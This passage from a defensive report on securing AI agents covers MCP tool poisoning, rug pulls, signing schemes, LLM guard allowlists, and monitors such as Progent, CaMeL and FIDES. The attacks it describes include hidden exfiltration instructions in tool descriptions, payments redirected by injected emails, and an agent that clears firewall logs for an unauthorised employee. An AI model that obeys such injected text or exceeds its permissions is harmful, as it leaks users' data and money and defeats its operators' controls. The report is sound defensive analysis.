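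The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines a tool's description as human-readable text about what the tool does, but it also relies on the model reading that text. For example, it suggests that a tool for opening a shopping basket should say in its description when baskets expire, so that the model can take this into account. Even an honest description is therefore partly an instruction to the model, and it occupies the same field that a dishonest one would.

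*MCPGuard* (2025) describes the best-known attack on the protocol, tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The calendar tool's description might contain correct directions for finding a free hour, followed by an instruction to send applicants' details to a stranger. It might also include a supposed general rule, such as that the model must call this tool before any other. Because the description is in the prompt from the start, the model could follow these instructions even on a task unrelated to calendars.

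The other problem is a change after approval, which security researchers call a rug pull. The firm reads a harmless description and approves the tool, and later the server sends a different description. The protocol allows a server's list of tools to change. It recommends that the server notify clients that have asked for such notices, but the notice does not include what changed, and a hostile server could choose not to send it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, reports that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

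### What Windows requires of tool servers

In May 2025 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would have a registry of MCP servers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Microsoft, 2025) lists five requirements for inclusion: code signing, tool definitions that cannot change at runtime, security testing of the server's interfaces, package identity (which lets Windows recognise the installed package a program belongs to) and a declaration of the privileges the server needs.

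The first two conditions are more useful together. A code signature covers the files in a package. If those files include the tool descriptions, and the running server is not allowed to send any others, the signature also covers the words the model reads.

Microsoft wrote that the conditions would prevent "classes of attack like tool poisoning". It used "tool poisoning" for unvetted or low-quality servers that expose dangerous functions, a broader problem than hidden instructions. It also warned that the conditions might change and the first private preview might not enforce every protection.

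The documentation now gives a more detailed picture, though it still describes pre-release software:

| Condition announced in May 2025 | Position in the current documentation |
|---|---|
| Mandatory code signing | Absent from the requirements for running a server in containment |
| Tool definitions that cannot change at runtime | The server's answers must match its manifest, or it loses "default mode" |
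| Security testing of interfaces | Absent from the requirements for running in containment |
| Package identity | Required for running in containment |
| Declared privileges | A server declares which user folders it wants, and Windows asks the user |

Windows may still check signatures at another point, such as when it installs a package. But the documentation better supports the claim that Windows keeps a server's tool descriptions from changing than the claim that it requires them to be signed.

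According to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*, the developer's manifest contains a copy of the server's responses to two requests, one for its name, version and capabilities and the other for its list of tools. The example is a stock-control server with a single tool, described as listing all active products. When the server runs, its responses must match the copy exactly, including the descriptions and schemas. The copy also lets an agent's software discover the tools without starting the server.

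This check would catch a server that passes inspection and later fetches a new description from the internet. But if a developer published an update with the same harmful sentence in the server and its manifest, the two would still match and the check would miss it. Microsoft tells developers to change the manifest whenever they change the server. Someone would have to review the new manifest to find the harmful sentence.

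Bundles also get weaker protection than servers in Windows's own package format. Microsoft says that bundles cannot yet run in containment, and that developers must turn on a setting that reduces protections to test one. Servers in the Windows format need a manifest with the same copied answers and always run contained, in a separate session under a separate account. They can reach the internet, but they need the user's consent to open the user's files. The user gives that consent to the application that uses the servers, not to each server. If the recruiter lets the calendar server read a folder, every other server that the same application uses can read it too.

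Microsoft announced in November 2025 that all traffic between agents and registered servers would also go through a proxy, which authenticates the caller, enforces permissions and keeps a log. How the registry checks clients and manages consent remains largely undocumented, so Origin had to reverse-engineer its software to study this. Outsiders must therefore rely mostly on Microsoft's own description to judge how strictly Windows applies its rules.

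### Signing each version of a tool definition

In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an addition to MCP for signing tool definitions. The provider puts the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions into one definition and signs all of it. Any change requires a new version and a new signature.

Suppose the recruiting firm wants to use a calendar tool, version 1.2, whose description says that it returns the interviewers' free hours for a given week. The firm's software first verifies the provider's signature. Since it has not seen the tool before, it shows the definition to the security team, who read it and approve. The software then stores

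(tool, version, *H*(*D*), permissions),

where *D* is the content of the definition and *H* is a hash function, as in ordinary code signing.

A month later, somebody adds a sentence telling the model to include each applicant's telephone number in every calendar search. The provider's server would then receive the numbers. What the software does next depends on who made the edit and how:

| The edit | Signature | Stored approval | Result |
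|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes the text on the server without the private key | Invalid | Not consulted | The software rejects the tool |
| The provider signs the new text but still calls it version 1.2 | Valid | Same version, different hash | The software asks for approval again |
| The provider signs it as version 1.3 | Valid | Newer version | The software asks for approval again |

The software checks the signature to detect changes made by an intruder, and checks the stored hash and version number to detect changes made by the provider. If the server sends an older signed version, the software logs a warning and allows or blocks that version according to the firm's policy.

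In the second and third cases, the software can detect only that the definition has changed. A person still has to read the new sentence and see what is wrong with it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that requests for re-approval need careful design, and a recruiter who sees one for every minor update may stop reading them. They support their security claims by reasoning from the design and provide sample code to show that it is feasible, but they report no tests against attackers.

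Bhatt and colleagues also claim that ETDI counters tool poisoning, but they use the term to mean impersonation. In their example, an attacker copies the name, description and claimed publisher of a trusted document scanner. Signatures suit this problem well because the impostor cannot sign with the real publisher's key. The claim does not cover a publisher who signs hidden instructions with its own key.

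Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull shows another gap. A user approves a wallpaper tool, and its provider then changes the code on the server so that the tool also uploads financial documents. The name and version stay the same, and if the description does too, the signature and hash still match. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the answers it returns, but the tool could steal the documents without changing its interface. Only an enforced limit on what the tool can read would stop the theft. Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine that checks each call, and they note that it works only if every access goes through it.

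A publisher can also sign the code. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) considers releases in which one signature covers the manifest, the code and the other software it depends on. The agent's software stores the publisher's key and uses it to verify every later release. This check would reveal whether someone had altered the wallpaper tool's code in transit, but it would not reveal a hidden routine or a compromised dependency in the official release, because the valid signature would cover those too. If the tool runs on the provider's own computers, the user never receives the code and so cannot verify it.

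Checking descriptions alone can be simpler. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that clients store a hash of each description when they first register the tool and raise an alert if it changes. This needs no keys or cooperation from the provider, so clients could start at once. It would catch all three edits to the calendar tool but would not show who made them, so it could not distinguish the provider's update from an intruder's. The study also recommends signatures and allowlists of servers.

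### What the protocol and its registry say about signing

MCP itself includes none of this. In the version of July 28, 2026, a tool definition has fields for the name, title, description, icons, schemas and annotations, but none for a signature or hash. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nothing about signing tools. In August, the protocol's maintainers wrote that most of the recent security work had gone into authorisation, which controls who may use a server and on whose behalf.

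Signing is not a listed priority for the next release of the Model Context Protocol either. The November 2026 roadmap, which targets March 30, 2027 for that release, names five priority areas. One covers agent identity and security for businesses, and the work planned there concerns how agents prove who they are to servers. A proposal to sign tool definitions could still succeed, but the maintainers warn that proposals outside the priority areas will wait longer and must meet a higher standard.

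The maintainers have preferred to let clients decide what to trust. For example, annotations let a server make claims about how its tool behaves. According to a March 2026 Model Context Protocol post, the specification treats these claims as hints. Clients must distrust them by default and decide how much weight to give them based on what they know about the server. Signing is compatible with this approach because a signature would help a client confirm which server it was dealing with.

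*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes wrapping MCP messages in an outer layer that can carry signatures over tool definitions, which leaves the core protocol unchanged. Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force and revised it in August. It is one person's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard.

The official MCP registry, which is separate from the Windows one and still in preview, checks the names people publish under. According to its readme on pkg.go.dev, a publisher must log in to a GitHub account to use a name based on that account, and must prove control of a web domain to use a name based on that domain. This makes it harder to pose as an established company, but it does not stop a server from later changing the descriptions it sends to clients. The Model Context Protocol project calls the registry "quite permissive" and removes only illegal content, malware,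 spam and completely broken servers. Vaquill, which publishes guides to MCP for lawyers, says the registry does not scan code.

### Signing a whole skill

Skills are easier to sign than tools on remote servers because the user normally has a complete copy. The Agent Skills *Specification*, the open format that many agents share, defines a skill as a folder with a main file of instructions and, optionally, scripts, reference documents and other material. The main file begins with up to six fields: the name, description, licence, compatibility, pre-approved tools and extra metadata. Like MCP tools, skills have no field for a signature or hash.

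NVIDIA has built a working scheme on this format. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature is a separate file that covers the entire folder, because the main instructions may refer an agent to any script or document inside. The user verifies the folder with NVIDIA's public certificate. Strict verification fails if anyone has changed or added a file.

The user has to choose the strict setting, though. When NVIDIA announced the scheme, which it described as an experiment, its sample commands included an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option on, the check would still pass if somebody added a document to the interview skill. The documentation recommends strict verification for production unless there is a recorded reason to allow additions.

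NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes signing as the last step in a longer process. NVIDIA first scans a skill for security problems, then searches for duplicates, then runs trials in which agents attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill. The skill's owner also fills in a card that states its purpose and known risks. The signature shows that the user has the same files that went through this process, but NVIDIA says that "signing does not prove a skill is safe".

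Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can also deliver skills directly through an optional protocol extension finalised in September 2026. In Arcade's account of the late draft, the server lists a SHA-256 hash and a size for each file, and the client can refuse a file that does not match. This check detects a damaged download or later tampering with a stored copy. It is weaker than a signature because whoever controls the server can replace both the file and its hash.

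The extension lets a provider correct a skill once and send the new version to every connected agent. OpenAI's implementation instead saves a copy when a developer submits the skill, and users keep getting that reviewed copy even if the provider later edits the skill on the server. Arcade's writer thinks this loses the extension's main feature. But it helps anyone who wants to approve skills before use, because an automatic update would reach their agents before anyone at the firm had read it.

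Researchers have asked for more safeguards than the formats now offer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends that authors sign their packages and that users stay on a chosen version instead of always moving to the latest one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a signing protocol with a public log of releases as future work.

### A description that was harmful when first signed

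Suppose the sentence about telephone numbers was already in version 1.2 of the calendar tool when the firm first saw it. The provider's signature is valid. There is no earlier version to compare, so the software asks the security team for approval. The team misses the sentence among the instructions on date formats and approves the tool. The software stores a hash of the harmful description, and because the hash matches on every later check, it accepts the tool each time.

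The check works as designed here, because it only tests whether the text has changed since approval. Catching text that was unsafe when it was approved depends on the review, and automated review is unreliable. In tests reported in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, scanning descriptions for suspicious patterns rejected fewer than half of the attack scenarios. A careful human reviewer may do better with one short description, but an agent may load dozens, and a skill can include scripts and long reference documents.

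Supporters of signing reply that it still helps once somebody discovers the harm. Microsoft gave revocation and provenance as reasons for requiring code signatures. If the calendar provider signs everything with one key, withdrawing trust in that key can block all its tools, including harmful ones that nobody has found yet. Without a reliable identity, defenders would have to find and remove each copy separately. Marketplaces already act against publishers as well as individual files. OpenClaw, for instance, automatically bans publishers whose skills its malware scanner flags.

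This argument is good if an identity is hard to replace. An established software company with a verified certificate has customers to lose and cannot easily start again under another name, but a publisher whose identity is only a GitHub account can open a new one the same day. Revocation also has to reach the user. The client-side check that Bhatt and colleagues publish runs when a tool is new or has changed, and it does not look up withdrawn keys, so the firm's software would need to do that separately. By the time a revocation reaches the firm, the provider might already have the telephone numbers of everyone the firm had interviewed.

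## The case for allowlisting what a model may read and do

The calendar tool with the harmful description causes harm in two steps. The model reads the sentence about telephone numbers, and the agent's software then sends the numbers to the provider. An allowlist could interrupt either step. The firm could let the model read only text that fits an approved list, or let it read anything but permit only approved actions. Evidence that one of these methods works is only weak evidence that the other does.

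### Why exact matching fails for free text

A list of approved hashes works well for fixed text, such as the firm's scoring instruction. The firm can do nearly the same for a template with blanks, such as a request to move an interview, if each blank accepts only a date or a reference number in a set format.

Most of what people write to an agent doesn't follow a template. A bank customer can ask for their balance in thousands of ways, so an allowlist of exact wordings would reject almost every request.

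*LLMZ+* (Pawelek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact match with a judgement about context. The idea comes from company firewalls, where administrators list the network traffic they permit and block everything else. A second language model, the guard, reads each message before the agent does. The guard passes on only messages that it can fully interpret, that read like natural customer-service conversation, and that are relevant to the agent's business. It also checks the agent's replies before they go out. When it blocks something, a human operator can review the message or take over the conversation.

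Like a software allowlist, the guard should be able to stop attacks that nobody has seen before. It should reject a message in an unfamiliar code, for example, because customers don't write to their bank in code. This reasoning only works for agents with a narrow job, and Pawelek and colleagues exclude general-purpose assistants, whose users choose the topic.

### How LLMZ+ performed

The test imitated a financial company's chatbot that helps customers log in and confirm their balance. The attacks came from a public collection of jailbreak prompts, and the legitimate messages came from real users of similar chatbots. The guard gave each message a risk score from 0 to 10, and the software blocked any message scoring at or above a chosen threshold. The published results cover 71 messages.

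The smallest guard, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, began to miss attacks at a threshold of 6 and missed too many at 9 and 10. At lower thresholds it blocked more legitimate messages, mostly ones containing dates, addresses or social security numbers. Pawelek and colleagues consider 6 to 7 the best range for this model. Two larger Llama models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, blocked no legitimate messages at thresholds from 1 to 5 and detected nearly all the attacks. When the researchers added a limit on message length to the 70-billion-parameter guard, it scored every attack 10 and every legitimate message 0, so it made no errors at any threshold.

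The length limit probably explains much of the perfect result. Pawelek and colleagues write that such a limit can block the vast majority of these attacks, because jailbreak prompts usually need a lot of text. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the guard would detect a short attack that resembles a customer's question. The attacks also came from an existing collection, so nobody had designed them to get past this guard.

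The scoring method also makes the guard look better at catching attacks. The smallest model scored each message ten times and the larger ones three times, and the researchers kept the highest score. They describe this as the worst case, which is true for legitimate messages, but for attacks it is closer to the best case because the guard had several chances to detect each one. A company that scores each message once, as the researchers suggest for production, might miss more attacks.

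### What is lost when approval becomes a judgement

Pawelek and colleagues write that LLMZ+ "guarantees" that conversations stay within predefined uses. An exact list can offer such a guarantee because the meaning of a text can't affect a comparison of hashes. The guard has to interpret the attacker's words, so they can affect its answer. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a guard model is itself open to injection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accept that such a filter makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to deceive two models, but they don't think it can rule attacks out.

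The firm also loses the ability to inspect its own list. An auditor can read an exact allowlist and see everything it permits. With a guard model, the auditor can read its instructions and test some examples, but can't know in advance which messages it will pass.

Even if the guard never makes a mistake about context, a relevant message can still be harmful. If an agent's job is to pay bills, an email with new bank details for a supplier is ordinary business, so a guard that checks for relevance would probably let it through.

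### Controlling actions instead

The other form of allowlisting lets the agent read that email but limits what it can do afterwards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues aim to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action.

Their simplest design is a fixed menu of actions. A shop's chatbot might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password, and nothing else. The model reads the customer's message and picks an item, but it never sees the result, which could contain further instructions. A hostile message can make it pick the wrong item but can't add a new one. The permitted actions can therefore be listed exactly again, even though customers can write whatever they like.

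Agents with more varied work need a reference monitor, a check outside the model that actions must pass before they take effect. Narisetty and colleagues give three classical requirements for the monitor: it must check every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. Tool calls are a convenient place for the check because an agent affects the outside world through them and each call has a definite form, with a tool name and a set of inputs. Software can compare the account number in a payment with an approved one without interpreting any prose.

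The monitor also needs a policy for what to allow. The usual starting point is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), a position paper from Purdue University and IBM Research, argues that developers should deliberately apply this and other principles that have guided computer security for five decades.

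### Taking tools away after an untrusted read

One policy is to withdraw dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that summarises an email and can also fetch web pages. An instruction in the email could make it fetch an address that contains the user's account number, which would send the number to whoever runs the website. If a monitor revokes the fetching tool when the agent opens the email, the model can still request the page, but the monitor will refuse the request.

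Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that this works under certain conditions. The agent must follow a plan fixed in advance, and the monitor must permanently revoke every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The agent then leaks only what it would leak if its model ignored all injected instructions. The theorem covers injections that each cause a single tool call, and it assumes that neither secrets nor the monitor's answers affect when the model obeys them.

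If the agent reads the email before giving up its tool for sending messages, an injected call can go out before the tool is removed.

This policy blocks many tasks that require an agent to read something and then act on it. For example, an agent that loses its payment tool when it opens an invoice can't pay that invoice. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every call would also count as secure by this standard, so a developer has to measure separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. To let an agent act after reading, the monitor needs more precise rules about which actions to allow, or a way to track what the untrusted text has influenced.

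### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to everything computed from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label specifies who may read it.

When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more cautious label. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, the permitted readers of a combination of *x* and *y* are

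readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Suppose the office manager and the accountant are allowed to read the firm's bank statement, and the office manager and a recruiter are allowed to read a memo. Only the office manager is then allowed to read a summary of both.

The integrity labels support a rule that a program becomes untrusted when it reads untrusted data, and that an untrusted program may not authorise an important action. Narisetty and colleagues trace this rule to Biba's model, a classical account of how to protect data from improper changes. The software assigns labels by where data came from, without interpreting the words, so an attacker cannot change an instruction's label by rephrasing it.

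Unlike the labels in Prompt Fencing, these stay outside the model, and the monitor enforces them whatever the model does.

### One invoice and two payees

Three systems apply these ideas differently, as one task shows. Suppose the recruiting firm's office manager asks an agent to find this month's invoice from the cleaning company and pay it. The agent can search the inbox and send money. The genuine invoice is for £480 and gives the company's account number. An attacker has also sent an email saying that the payment should go to a different account. An unprotected agent may read both emails and pay the attacker.

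### Progent checks each call against a list of rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a monitor between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on the arguments. For the cleaning bill, a rule might be:

`allow send_money when recipient = <cleaner's account> and amount = 480`

Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule covers. Writing a new list by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts the policy and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The task could then go as follows:

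1. The policy model reads the manager's request, before the agent has opened any email, and drafts a policy that allows searching the inbox. It does not yet allow payments, because nobody has supplied an account number.
2. The agent finds the genuine invoice. The policy model proposes a rule that allows a payment of £480 to the account on it.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the proposed policy with the current one. The proposal would allow a call that the current policy blocks, so the system asks the manager for approval. The manager compares the account number with the firm's records and agrees.
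4. The agent opens the attacker's email and tries to pay the other account. No rule allows that recipient, so the monitor blocks the call and returns an error message that tells the agent to carry on with the manager's task.
5. The agent pays the cleaning company.

The attacker's email might also fool the policy model into proposing a rule for the attacker's account. The solver would recognise this as a new permission, and the manager could refuse it. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that a policy *P* allows, the system adopts a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

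*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, much as they do in Rajagopalan and Rao's chains of signed prompts.

The protection is weaker if the agent finds both emails in a single search, because the policy model might then put the attacker's account in the first payment rule, and the manager would have to notice the error. It is also weaker if the manager approves payments in general. Dongol analyses an agent whose user approves one use of a tool without fixing its arguments, and shows that an injected call can use up the approval before the legitimate call arrives. For the invoice, the manager should approve the exact account and amount.

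### What the Progent results depend on

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%. On ASB, another test of agents under indirect injection, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

In these tests the software approved every request for new permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee that permissions only grow with approval did not contribute to the 1.0% result. The improvement came from a deterministic monitor enforcing rules that a language model had written, and it depended on the quality of those rules. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone, written before the agent read anything untrusted, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every new permission,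 no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates included requests for new permissions, so these requests would rarely have interrupted the reviewer.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without already knowing which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

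Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks for this reason. Both tried to make the agent favour a different, legitimate hotel, which required no unusual tool call.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent opens the inbox

CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the manager's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, without ever seeing the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails, but it has no tools and can return only the information specified in the plan. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

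For the cleaning bill, the plan might look like this:

```
emails = search_emails("cleaning invoice")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", emails)
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The attacker's email cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before anyone opened the inbox. But the email can still lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's account, and the same three-line program would then pay the wrong person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limitation in an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss, where text hidden in the calendar can change the message but not the recipient.

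CaMeL's interpreter therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it, and it passes these records on to anything derived from the value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its untrusted label. The attacker's account number would keep its label too.

When the interpreter reaches `send_money`, it runs a policy for that tool, which is a short function that examines the arguments and their labels and answers "allow" or "deny". Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule for payments in temporal logic, a notation for statements about every step of a program:

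**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "always, in every possible run". Under the rule, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source, so the attacker gets no money.

The cleaning company gets nothing either, because its account number also came from an email. The interpreter records where a number came from, but not whose account it is. To get the bill paid, the firm would need to supply the account from a source it trusts, such as the manager's request or a list of approved suppliers. A slightly looser rule could then allow the amount to come from the email. An attacker might inflate the bill, but the money would still go to the cleaning company.

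Nikolaou and colleagues' own system checks each program before it runs. The program above shows that the payee will come from the quarantined model, so their checker could reject the program before the agent opens any email and have the privileged model rewrite it. They could express 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo as checks of this kind. The other six depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file.

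Narisetty and colleagues report that, in its creators' tests, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The protection is strong and the loss of utility small, but each task becomes considerably more expensive, and CaMeL's creators showed that some information can still leak through side channels. Developers also have to rebuild their agents around CaMeL's interpreter. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) adds that CaMeL's version of Python does not let a plan define its own functions, which limits the programs an agent can write.

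### FIDES hides untrusted text from the model that acts

Costa and colleagues propose FIDES, a system in which the main model chooses each step after seeing the results of the last one, rather than following a plan fixed in advance. FIDES keeps a label on the whole conversation.

The conversation about the cleaning bill starts out labeled as trusted, because it contains only the manager's request. When the agent searches the inbox, FIDES stores the emails' text in memory and shows the model only variable names. The model has not seen anything untrusted, so the conversation keeps its trusted label. What happens next depends on how the model gets the payment details.

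The model may request the text of the emails. FIDES then replaces the variable names with that text and marks the conversation as untrusted. After that, the policy check blocks any payment the model tries to make, whether to the attacker's account or the cleaning company's.

Alternatively, the model may ask a quarantined model to extract the account and amount into new variables, and then request a payment using those variables without ever seeing what is in them. The request comes from a trusted conversation, but the account number is untrusted. Costa and colleagues' general rule for consequential actions would block this payment too. It requires

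label(call) ⊔ label(payee) ⊔ label(amount) = trusted,

where ⊔ stands for taking the more cautious label.

However, Costa and colleagues applied a looser rule to `send_money` in their AgentDojo test, which checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. Under that rule, the attacker's email could lead the quarantined model to return the wrong account, and FIDES would allow the payment. They acknowledge that the quarantined model can be manipulated this way and that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments. A policy can also set different requirements for different arguments. In one of their examples, the recipient of a message must be trusted, but the text may come from the web. A firm could similarly require a trusted payee for invoices but allow an untrusted amount.

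Sometimes the main model needs a fact from an email before it can decide what to do, such as whether an invoice has arrived. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer this with yes or no. A policy can then let the main model see the answer and keep working, because a yes or no can't contain an instruction. The attacker could still cause a wrong answer.

Confidentiality labels matter when the attacker wants information instead of money. Suppose the email asked the agent to forward the firm's bank statement. The statement's label lists the people who may read it, and the attacker is not among them. A policy that strictly enforces confidentiality would stop the agent from sending the statement to the attacker, even if the request came from a trusted conversation.

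### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues combined AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with attacks meant to trigger extra tool calls. They counted 152 successful injections against GPT-4o with no defence, after correcting cases the benchmark had misjudged. With FIDES's variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks on, none did. Because the attacks aimed at extra calls, this result shows little about an attack that only changes the payee in a payment the user asked for.

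The same checks also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent that had labels but no hidden variables. The benefit of hiding the text is that the agent can finish more work while the checks are on. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in each of AgentDojo's four settings when there was no attack, using OpenAI's o1 model:

| Setting | No label checks | Label checks on an ordinary agent | Label checks with FIDES |
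|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 16 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks, the comparison that Costa and colleagues emphasise. It completed about 23 points fewer than the agent without checks. Their description of this loss as modest fits office work much better than banking. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. Some of the other failures came from models handling variables badly. FIDES did better with o1 than with GPT-4o, so newer models might reduce that part of the loss.

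These figures don't show whether FIDES is better or worse than CaMeL. CaMeL's 77% comes from a different model, and from tasks under attack.

### Where the wrong payment stops

| System | What the attacker's email can influence | Why the payment call fails | How the attacker could still get paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The agent and the model that updates the policy | No rule allows the attacker's account | Someone approves a rule that is too broad or names the attacker's account |
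| CaMeL | The quarantined model | The account number came from an email | The payment policy accepts an untrusted payee |
| FIDES | The quarantined model, and the main model if it opens the emails | The conversation or the account number is untrusted | The policy checks the call and ignores the payee's label |

All three systems let the agent read the attacker's email, but they block the payment when the agent tries to make it. None of them can determine which account belongs to the cleaning company, so the firm has to provide that information, either as a list of approved suppliers or as a decision by the manager.

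The systems also treat whatever the user types as trusted. If the manager pastes the account number from the attacker's email into the request, CaMeL and FIDES will label it as trusted, and Progent may generate a rule that allows it. For this reason, Narisetty and colleagues regard the first assignment of labels as a weak foundation for every later check.

### Which controls are in products

Progent is the easiest of the three to add to an existing agent. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and to OpenHands, a finished coding agent. The attack success rate fell to around 1% in each case. The researchers built these integrations themselves, so they don't show that the companies behind those products have adopted Progent. For OpenHands, they ran Progent as a proxy, a separate program that the agent's traffic passes through,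 so they did not have to change the agent's code. A proxy can't check built-in tools whose calls bypass it, so this setup may not meet the requirement that a reference monitor check every action.

FIDES has gone further towards deployment than CaMeL, whose code is public but would require a company to rewrite its agent. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a deployed version of FIDES that treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. An allowlist would normally withhold permission after such an oversight.

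The Windows proxy for registered tool servers is a comparable control, and the Agent Skills format has a field for pre-approved tools. Permissions for whole tools are useful when a task doesn't need a particular tool. For example, the agent that scores CVs doesn't need to be able to send money. An agent that pays invoices does need the payment tool, so protecting it from the attacker's email requires a rule about whom it may pay or a record of where the account number came from.

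## The view that no boundary inside a prompt can be relied on

Progent, CaMeL and FIDES all use software outside the model to block a payment to the attacker. Some security specialists think developers will have to rely on such software as long as applications use the present kind of language model. They accept that labels and tags in a prompt make an attack less likely to succeed, but they would not depend on them where one successful attack could do serious harm.

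### The argument from next-token prediction

David C's article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and does nothing else with a prompt.
2. It therefore has no enforced line between instructions and data, since both are text that affects the prediction.
3. Engineers cured SQL injection by enforcing a difference that already existed, because a database handles commands and stored values differently.
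4. A language model has no such difference to enforce, so the cure for SQL injection has no counterpart.
5. Developers should expect some injections to succeed, and design the rest of the system to limit the damage.

David C applies this to the usual defences, which try to detect injections, train models to put the developer's instructions first, or mark which text is data. In his view, they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks the problem will probably last.

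David C also expects a wave of breaches like those from SQL injection if companies don't design for prompt injection as they add language models to most kinds of application. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, over a decade after researchers first described them. By then many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Years of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare.

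Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, compares language models to the old American telephone network in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network sent its control signals along the same path as voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, much as Suo's design relies on a secret word for deleting files. But the underlying weakness remained until the 1980s, when a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel.

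Schneier doubts that engineers can do the same for a language model, because people want its behavior to depend on the text it reads. His reason would apply even to an assistant that didn't work by next-token prediction.

### Why a language model is a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Suppose the recruiting firm's print server can read every file. A temporary worker who isn't allowed to open the salary records asks the server to print them, and it does, because it checks only its own permissions. The firm can fix this by making the server check the requester's permissions.

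That fix requires the software to know who is asking. If the recruiting assistant reads a recruiter's request and forty CVs, then tries to send an email, the software can list everything the model read but can't tell which text led to the email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he thinks developers can reduce this risk but not remove it.

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) use the same idea in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In one scenario, a firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

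In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs security updates to clear the firewall logs as well. The agent complies because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee doesn't belong to the IT group. The employee gives the instruction directly instead of hiding it in a document, so checking the employee's permissions would help, but even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not.

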